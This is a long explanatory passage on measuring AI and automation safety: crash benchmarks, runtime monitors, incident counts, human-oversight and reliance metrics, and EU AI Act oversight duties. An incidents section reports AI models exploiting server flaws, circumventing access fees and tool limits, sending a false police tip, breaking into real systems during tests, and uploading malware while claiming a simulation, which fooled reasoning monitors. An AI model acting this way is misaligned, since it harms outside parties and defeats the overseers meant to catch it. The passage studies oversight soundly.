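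The benchmark still can't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and crashes are more frequent late at night. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and many drive older cars with fewer safety features. The comparison therefore estimates what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, not how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says the figures do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides separately before each software release.

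An average over all crashes can also hide where the benefit comes from. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15 against 404) but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169). These counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as another driver running into a stationary taxi, so they measure only indirectly how well the software drives.

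The 271.3 million miles also span many software versions and an expanding service. Waymo wrote in an earlier update that safety had remained robust even though its operating environment had changed substantially, with airport trips added and a larger service area around San Francisco. A low crash rate throughout such changes is some evidence that the next change will also go well. It is weaker evidence than the same distance driven on one version and the same roads, because a single faulty update could affect every car at once.

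### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure

Before removing the driver, companies test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel and count how often the car disengages from autonomous mode. Even the number of disengagements per mile can be misleading. Suppose two companies test identical software on identical roads. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely. The cautious company will report more disengagements, although its tests are probably safer. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by testing on empty suburban roads.

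A count of disengagements also doesn't measure their severity. The driver may have taken over to prevent a fatal collision or merely because they disliked the car's choice of lane. Engineers can learn more by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover and counting only the cases that would have ended in a crash, although the result depends on how realistically the simulator models other road users. The measure doesn't apply to a car without a driver, because nobody is there to take over.

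### Monitors that stop the system

A system acting alone can still have an automatic safeguard. A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system as it works and stops it, or switches it to a safe fallback, when an error seems likely. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, score a monitor with three numbers:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
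- residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = useful work done without the monitor − useful work done with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. Suppose the X-ray software in the screening van makes 55 errors on 1,000 films, and a monitor blocks 100 of its outputs, of which 33 are wrong and 67 are right. If every error counts equally and blocking an output is always safe, the safety gain is 0.033, the residual hazard 0.022 and the availability cost 0.067. The monitor removes 60% of the errors but also withholds 7% of the correct results.

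These numbers resemble the selective risk and coverage of a system that refuses doubtful cases, but they can also include harm caused by refusing. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings. When they scored only whether it rejected unsafe landing sites, it removed about 80% of the hazard (a gain of 0.805, with 0.195 remaining). When they scored the site where the drone would come down, the gain was only 0.108 and the remaining hazard was 0.212. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road. Rejecting a good site can therefore make the landing more dangerous, and the safety gain can be negative.

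A simulated self-driving car showed a similar gap. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, glare or other faults disturbed the camera. Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors while reducing availability by just 0.065. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. One false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could set off again, so it would lose less driving time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which no real car can do, so the monitor might prevent fewer accidents on the road.

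Testing a monitor on labelled images is much cheaper than testing it as part of a car or drone, but the results can be far too optimistic. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the alternative, which is to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions it made.

Monitors also differ in what they can detect. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds and apply them to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the software was designed for. The second compares properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks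 for patterns inside the network that differ from those that accompany correct detections. If fog blurs the image while the aircraft is in the right position, the first monitor won't detect a problem. If the network misreads an image that looks ordinary, only the third might detect the error. An operator therefore has to measure the monitors together as well as individually, because a second monitor that catches the same errors as the first adds little safety but brings its own false alarms.

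### Incidents in real use

Even a long test leaves out situations that arise in use, so operators also record incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
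- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

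Such reports reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but they rarely include the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Pan and colleagues recommend using them only to classify causes.

Even a large sample can miss severe failures if it leaves out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In September, Anthropic reported that this scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

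Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, but this is weak evidence of safety because many of the models had no internet access and so no opportunity to attack a real system. The original scan covered 141,000 transcripts from tests where access seemed possible, and three incidents among them is a rate of one in 47,000. Neither rate can be applied to ordinary use, because the tests instructed the models to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards. The rates also depend on whether incidents or runs are counted, since the four incidents involved seven separate runs. The October report covered milder behaviour, so it could describe further cases without contradicting the September scan.

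The recorded count is roughly the true number of incidents multiplied by the share that someone detects. If a company has 40 incidents one year and detects a quarter of them, it records 10. If it has 20 the next year but detects three quarters, it records 15 and seems less safe than before. The company can estimate its detection rate by planting known violations in its logs and counting how many its monitors find, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones.

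Severe incidents aren't necessarily easier to detect. Anthropic was most concerned about an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, from which 15 systems installed it. In the company's tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event caught the other incidents but missed this one. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

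An operator can measure how often a failure occurs over a known number of runs by recreating the circumstances of an incident and running the model many times. In Anthropic's simulation of an incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true this time, so they may behave differently on real systems.

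## Measuring the person who supervises

A person who supervises a system does the job of a runtime monitor, and an evaluator can score the person in much the same way. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose doing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error by the system, either an inaccurate output or an unfair one.

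### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Output wrong (100) | Output right (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor flags it | 60 hits | 90 false alarms |
| Supervisor passes it | 40 misses | 810 correct passes |

The supervisor's hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that she flags, is 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs that she flags, is 10%. Only 60 of her 150 flags (40%) are correct, and she misses 40 errors.

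The hit rate alone says little about skill, because a supervisor who flagged everything would score 100%. Signal detection theory separates how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how much evidence she wants before raising a flag. It assumes that each output strikes her as more or less suspicious, that wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, and that she flags everything above some cut-off. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of output, then

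d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) and criterion = −½ × (Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)),

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and Z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right outputs arouse, in standard deviations. At zero she can't tell them apart. The criterion is the position of her cut-off. Zero lies midway between the two averages, and a higher value means that she wants more evidence. In the example, Z(0.6) is 0.25 and Z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and the criterion about 0.51.

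A supervisor with a low d′ may need training or a clearer display, whereas one whose criterion is too high may need only a reminder of the consequences of missing an error. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that an interface can shift the criterion without changing d′. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of words. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked without AI, but they were no better at telling real themes from false ones. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

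### When errors become rare

Now suppose developers improve the system until only 10 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong. If the supervisor's two rates stay the same, she flags 6 wrong outputs and 99 right ones, and only about 6% of her flags are correct. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, every error she finds takes nearly an hour and a half of work, up from twelve and a half minutes.

Her detection and false-alarm rates will probably not stay the same. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch goes on longer. Some of this decline may be reasonable. Suppose a missed error costs $40 and a false alarm $10. With 100 errors, the supervisor lowers the total cost from $4,000 to $2,500. With 10 errors and unchanged rates, she raises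 it from $400 to $1,150. With the same sensitivity, she does best by flagging only the most suspicious outputs, catching about one error in eleven and raising about two false alarms, but this only lowers the cost to about $384, not counting her pay. If a missed error cost $4,000 instead, employing her would be well worth it even with 10 errors and her original detection and false-alarm rates.

A falling hit rate can therefore mean that the supervisor has become worse at spotting errors (d′ falls) or only more reluctant to flag them (d′ holds steady and the criterion rises). An evaluator needs the false-alarm rate to tell which has happened.

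Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured how rarity affects people classifying images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. A majority vote of seven people did not help at 10%, because when people are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often. The students were labelling images rather than supervising an AI system, so the size of the effect may differ for supervisors.

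Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy with 290 participants on a commercial labelling platform. For every participant, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. Some participants also received feedback on a set of test images that was 20% cancerous, and others on a set that was 50% cancerous. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. An employer could similarly mix known errors into a supervisor's work and tell her afterwards which ones she missed.

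### Automation bias in an experiment with a coding agent

People may also miss errors because the output looks finished. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversaw a coding agent.

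Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it made an error that the automatic checks caught. In the remaining two, it introduced a silent defect that the checks missed, such as a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. They traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

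| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. The largest drop was between participants who checked anything and those who checked something relevant. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code would not reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Counting a supervisor's checks would therefore have credited almost all these participants with oversight.

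Participants' confidence was no better as a measure. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures either, but time did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not, although part of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect after finding it.

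Participants found 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a correct task in between. The second figure is based on only six people. The overall rate also depends heavily on the choice of defects, since participants resolved 8% of the hardest one and 75% of the easiest.

### How people supervise agents at work

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers responded to such requests without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

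Anthropic does not give the testers' false-alarm rate, so nobody can compute their d′ from the published figures. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests. If the testers had refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ would have been about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. That would make them half as sensitive as the supervisor in the example and far more reluctant to object.

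An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding their judgement to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that constant requests wear people down but pointed out that the automatic check still missed 11%. Anthropic made the check the default for many users in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, manual approval returns, so people still make some of the hardest decisions.

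The 97% approval rate in ordinary use doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans is more informative. Users may look harder at a plan because it raises questions they care about, though many rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than an error by the agent.

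Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The figures are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of these figures measures how many errors passed without an interruption.

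### Time, successful intervention and workload

A supervisor who notices every error may still act too late. Time to notice runs from the start of a failure until she detects it, and time to take over runs from then until she stops the system or takes control of it. If an agent issues a wrong refund every 30 seconds, and she takes four minutes to notice and one more to stop it, ten wrong refunds go out.

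The average time a supervisor takes to notice a failure can make her look better than she is, because it excludes the failures she never notices. If she notices 60 of 100 failures, in two minutes on average, that figure leaves out the other 40. A better measure is the share of all failures that she stops before the harm becomes irreversible. How long she has depends on the task. She may have an hour to recall a bank transfer but only seconds to prevent a car crash.

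Evaluators also need to measure the share of interventions that improve the outcome. If the supervisor in the first example intervenes whenever she raises a flag, at most 40% of her interventions can correct an error, and some of those may fail. In the coding experiment, participants who had found a defect by targeted testing failed to fix it in 4 of 30 cases. The number of interventions is not a substitute for this measure, because it can fall when the agent improves or when supervisors become inattentive. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, which fits an improving agent.

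Workload determines whether the supervisor can keep any of this up. Dissanayake and colleagues measured it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. Another measure is how much of a system's work a person must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so choosing by accuracy alone could leave a person with about a third more to review.

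The pace can also make careful review impossible. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of mistake they expected the system to make.

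### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

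Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, set out what the article expects the overseer to be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and interpret its outputs correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use an output, or override it
- intervene or halt the system in a safe state, for instance with a stop button

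These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for others. The oversight requirements did not change. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only bought itself time.

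Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a working stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer who meets every item might still miss most errors. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct errors. Such studies cost much more, and their results may not hold in another workplace or after an update. The researchers warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

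Testing overseers also takes longer when errors are rare. If they catch 80% of errors, an auditor needs about 250 errors to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If 1% of outputs are wrong, overseers must review about 25,000 outputs to encounter that many. Planting errors would shorten the test, but people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the result could overstate how well they perform at work. For questions of fairness, the auditor may not have an agreed right answer to use in counting errors.

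Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but that much of the cause lies with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and decides how overseers work. Article 26 does require deployers to choose competent people. However, overseers who are aware of the bias can still be affected by it, and proving that it affected a particular decision requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on human-AI interaction.

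### Objections to human oversight, and replies

Some critics doubt that human oversight belongs in law. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises their arguments, which draw mainly on Ben Green's study of 41 policy documents. Critics find little evidence that people and systems can reliably make better decisions together than either makes alone. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Organisations often adopt a system because it is supposed to outperform people, then appoint those same people to catch its mistakes. The presence of an overseer may also make a flawed system seem acceptable. Green therefore wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

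Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but reply that operators have caught automated errors in practice, and that researchers are learning what helps them. They argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Measurements can test much of this, though intentions are harder to measure. A low d′ suggests that the overseer lacks knowledge or attention, a slow takeover suggests that they lack the power to act in time, and a hit rate that falls during a shift suggests that the work is too monotonous for anyone to stay alert.

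Later proposals define effective oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding forms: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the joint result beats either alone. An overseer could succeed at the first and fail at the third, so evidence that one form is ineffective doesn't show that all of them are.

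The permission experiment strongly supports the critics where people approve one action after another, but it is weaker evidence about overseers who work in other ways. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs, others look for problems across many cases and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Someone who reviews a month of loan decisions together may find that the system rejects too many applicants from one group, which a colleague checking one application at a time could easily miss.

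## Measuring whether people rely on advice when they should

A person who takes advice from a system has to catch its errors, as a supervisor does, and also let it correct their own. A loan officer who ignores his credit-scoring software never adopts its mistakes, but he gains nothing when it is right and he is wrong. A measure of appropriate reliance has to count both the errors people catch and the corrections they accept. Researchers more often measure how much people say they trust the system, which is easier. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

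### What trust questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the most widely used questionnaire in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve into a single trust score.

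The original development of Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire was not thorough. It meets 6 of the 13 checks (46%) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction. Jian and colleagues did not define trust or report any test of the questionnaire's reliability or validity. They tested single words, then turned them into statements without explaining how.

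Other researchers have since done much of the missing validation. Psychologists first check that answers to items meant to measure the same attitude rise and fall together. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when they do. Factor analysis then estimates how many separate attitudes are needed to explain the answers. Finally, the scores should correlate with related measures and differ between systems that deserve different amounts of trust.

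Scharowski and colleagues ran all these checks with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one working well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Questionnaire scores differed clearly between good and bad systems. For the chatbot, the seven trust items averaged 4.57 when it worked well and 2.00 when it did not. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

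The single score did less well, because a model with one underlying attitude fitted the answers poorly. A model with two, trust and distrust, fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual thresholds. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95 and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Given the new results, Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust. Someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its references might answer 6 to every item, and a newcomer with no opinion might answer 2. Once the distrust items are reversed, their single scores would be 4.3 and 3.7, both near the middle of the scale. The evidence for two attitudes is not conclusive, because people sometimes misread negatively worded items, and that alone can make those items look like a separate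 factor.

Twelve items are too many for an experimenter who wants to ask again after every few decisions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reduces them to three:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

These three items were among those that agreed best with the full score and with people's stated intention to use the system. In two studies with about 180 people each, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones much as the full version did. It also detected differences in a system's integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity.

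Trust questionnaires may not all measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared Jian and colleagues' scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and found that they measured two different constructs. A finding about "trust" from one scale may therefore not hold for the other.

### Why the scores need not match behaviour

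Questionnaire scores predict what people say they will do much better than they predict what people do. In the first two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, people read short descriptions of AI systems but didn't use them. A statistical model that included their trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in their stated intention to use the systems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared a questionnaire score with how often people followed an AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the score accounted for about 18% of the variation. The questionnaires and tasks differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

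Trust scores and reliance can differ partly because of the other influences on reliance that Lee and See describe, such as workload and self-confidence. They can also differ because a trust score describes a person's attitude to the system as a whole, whereas people decide whether to rely on advice one case at a time. A loan officer may correctly believe that his software is right nine times in ten and still not know which recommendations to reject.

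### Deciding twice

Most researchers who observe reliance directly use a two-step experiment borrowed from earlier work on human advisers. The participant studies a case and records a decision, then sees the system's recommendation and decides again. Without the first decision, an experimenter cannot tell whether a person whose final decision matches the advice followed the system or reached the same decision independently.

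Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 old applications. For each one, he judges whether the borrower repaid, then sees the software's answer and can change his own. The bank knows which borrowers repaid, so it can score every answer.

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the officer does next | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 730 | Stays with his answer | 730 |
| Officer wrong, software right | 170 | Switches in 119, refuses in 51 | 119 |
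| Officer right, software wrong | 70 | Holds firm in 42, switches in 28 | 42 |
| Both wrong | 30 | Stays with his answer | 0 |

The officer is right 80% of the time at first and the software 90%. His final accuracy is 891 out of 1,000, or 89.1%.

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's. Here it is 907 out of 1,000, or 90.7%. This overstates the officer's reliance on the advice, because in 760 of those cases he had given the same answer before he saw it. The switch fraction leaves those cases out. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer, here 147 out of 240, or 61%.

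When the answer is a number, such as the value of a house, people can move part of the way. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If the officer first values a house at $200,000, sees the software's estimate of $240,000 and settles on $230,000, the weight is 30,000/40,000, or 0.75. For a yes-or-no answer, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the cases where the officer's first answer differs from the software's is the switch fraction.

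None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was good. If the house is really worth $190,000, the officer who scored 0.75 made his estimate much worse by following the advice. Likewise, an officer who switched to the software's answer in 147 disagreements would have a switch fraction of 61% whether or not the software was right. If it was right in all 147, his final accuracy would be 94.7%. If he adopted all 70 of its mistakes and only 77 of its corrections, his accuracy would be 80.7%. Schöffer et al., in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, complain that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality.

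### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong. For the loan officer,

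RAIR = 119/170 = 0.70 and RSR = 42/70 = 0.60.

(The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis misprints the formula for RSR and turns the weight of advice upside down.)

An RAIR and an RSR of 1 would mean that the officer always knew whose answer to use. Either score alone is easy to maximise, because someone who always switches has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Someone who switches at random in 61% of disagreements would have an RAIR of 0.61 and an RSR of 0.39, which add up to 1. The officer adopts 70% of the right recommendations that contradict him and 40% of the wrong ones. His two scores add up to 1.30, so he can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

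The two scores also show whether his involvement improves accuracy. He corrects 42 of the software's errors but wrongly overrides it in 51 other cases, so his final accuracy is just below the software's 90%.

RAIR and RSR ignore the 760 cases in which the officer and the software agreed from the start, because his behaviour in those cases doesn't show whose judgement he relied on. The scores are therefore less precise than a test of 1,000 cases would suggest. RSR is based on 70 cases, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and the margin for RAIR is about 7. The better the system, the fewer cases there are for measuring RSR. The ignored cases include 30 in which both the officer and the software were wrong. The software's agreement may have stopped him from reconsidering some of them, but the two-step experiment can't detect that.

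### Over-reliance, under-reliance and three views of the same cases

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers agree on that much but divide by different totals.

| Divide by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 58 of 100 (58%) | 51 of 900 (6%) |
| Only the wrong or right advice that could have changed a right or wrong first answer | 28 of 70 (40%) | 51 of 170 (30%) |
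| All disagreements | 28 of 240 (12%) | 51 of 240 (21%) |

The first row counts the 30 shared mistakes as over-reliance, although the officer would have made them anyway. The second row is 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR. The third uses Raees and Papangelis's formulas. Under the first two methods, the officer's main fault is following bad advice, but under the third it is rejecting good advice. A published over-reliance rate therefore means little unless the study also gives its denominator.

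The formulas rest on three ways of classifying outcomes, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The traditional view uses only the advice and the final decision. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, covers only disagreements. The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, classifies outcomes by whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The officer's 1,000 cases fall into the following categories under each view.

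| Outcome | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, stays right | 730 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, switches to right advice | 119 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, refuses right advice | 51 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
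| Right, refuses wrong advice | 42 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, switches to wrong advice | 28 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Both wrong, stays wrong | 30 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In a yes-or-no task, the traditional view counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final answer is right, so its total is the same 891 cases that give the accuracy of 89.1%. The only information it adds to accuracy is a division of the errors into two kinds. The dominance view is the most complete of the three because it covers every case and keeps track of the first answer. Its terms are unintuitive, however, because "beneficial over-reliance" describes someone who gave up a wrong answer for a right one, which most people would consider sensible.

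### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues used their measures to test whether people use advice better when the system explains it, a question on which earlier researchers had disagreed. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the results of 199. The fake reviews came from paid writers, so the right answers were known. The advice came from a simple text classifier that is right about 86% of the time.

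After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 more without feedback. For each review, they read it, made a decision, rated their confidence, saw the classifier's prediction and decided again. 100 participants saw only the prediction, while the other 99 also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier most. Participants received a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each right answer. At the end, they rated their trust in the system on four items.

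The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the classifier was right on eight and wrong on eight. With an ordinary selection it would have made only two or three mistakes, too few to measure self-reliance.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
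| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations raised RAIR by about nine points, which was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The small fall in RSR could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.54). People who saw explanations gained 2.5 points of accuracy from the advice, while the others lost 1.6. This difference was significant, but the groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly.

People who saw only the verdict adopted 30% of the right recommendations that contradicted their own answers and 28% of the wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar percentages suggest that they were reluctant to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, the shares were 39% and 31%, so people distinguished right from wrong advice a little better, mainly because they accepted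 more of the right advice.

The trust ratings hardly differed between the groups, so they did not reflect any of this. Within the groups, people with higher ratings had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They were more likely to switch to wrong answers as well as right ones, which shows the limits of trying to raise trust.

One limit of the experiment is that people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the advice. If their first answers were equally accurate whether the classifier was right or wrong, each person's RAIR and RSR were each calculated from only about four cases. The classifier was also wrong half the time, which is unusual for a source of advice, although participants did not know its accuracy.

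Deciding first may change what people do. They may defend their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low RAIR. Requiring a first decision also makes the method hard to use in workplaces where people see the advice and the case together. The researchers suggest instead training a model on decisions that people made without advice and using it to estimate each person's first decision, though this would introduce errors from the model's estimates.

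### Relying too little, or on the wrong cases

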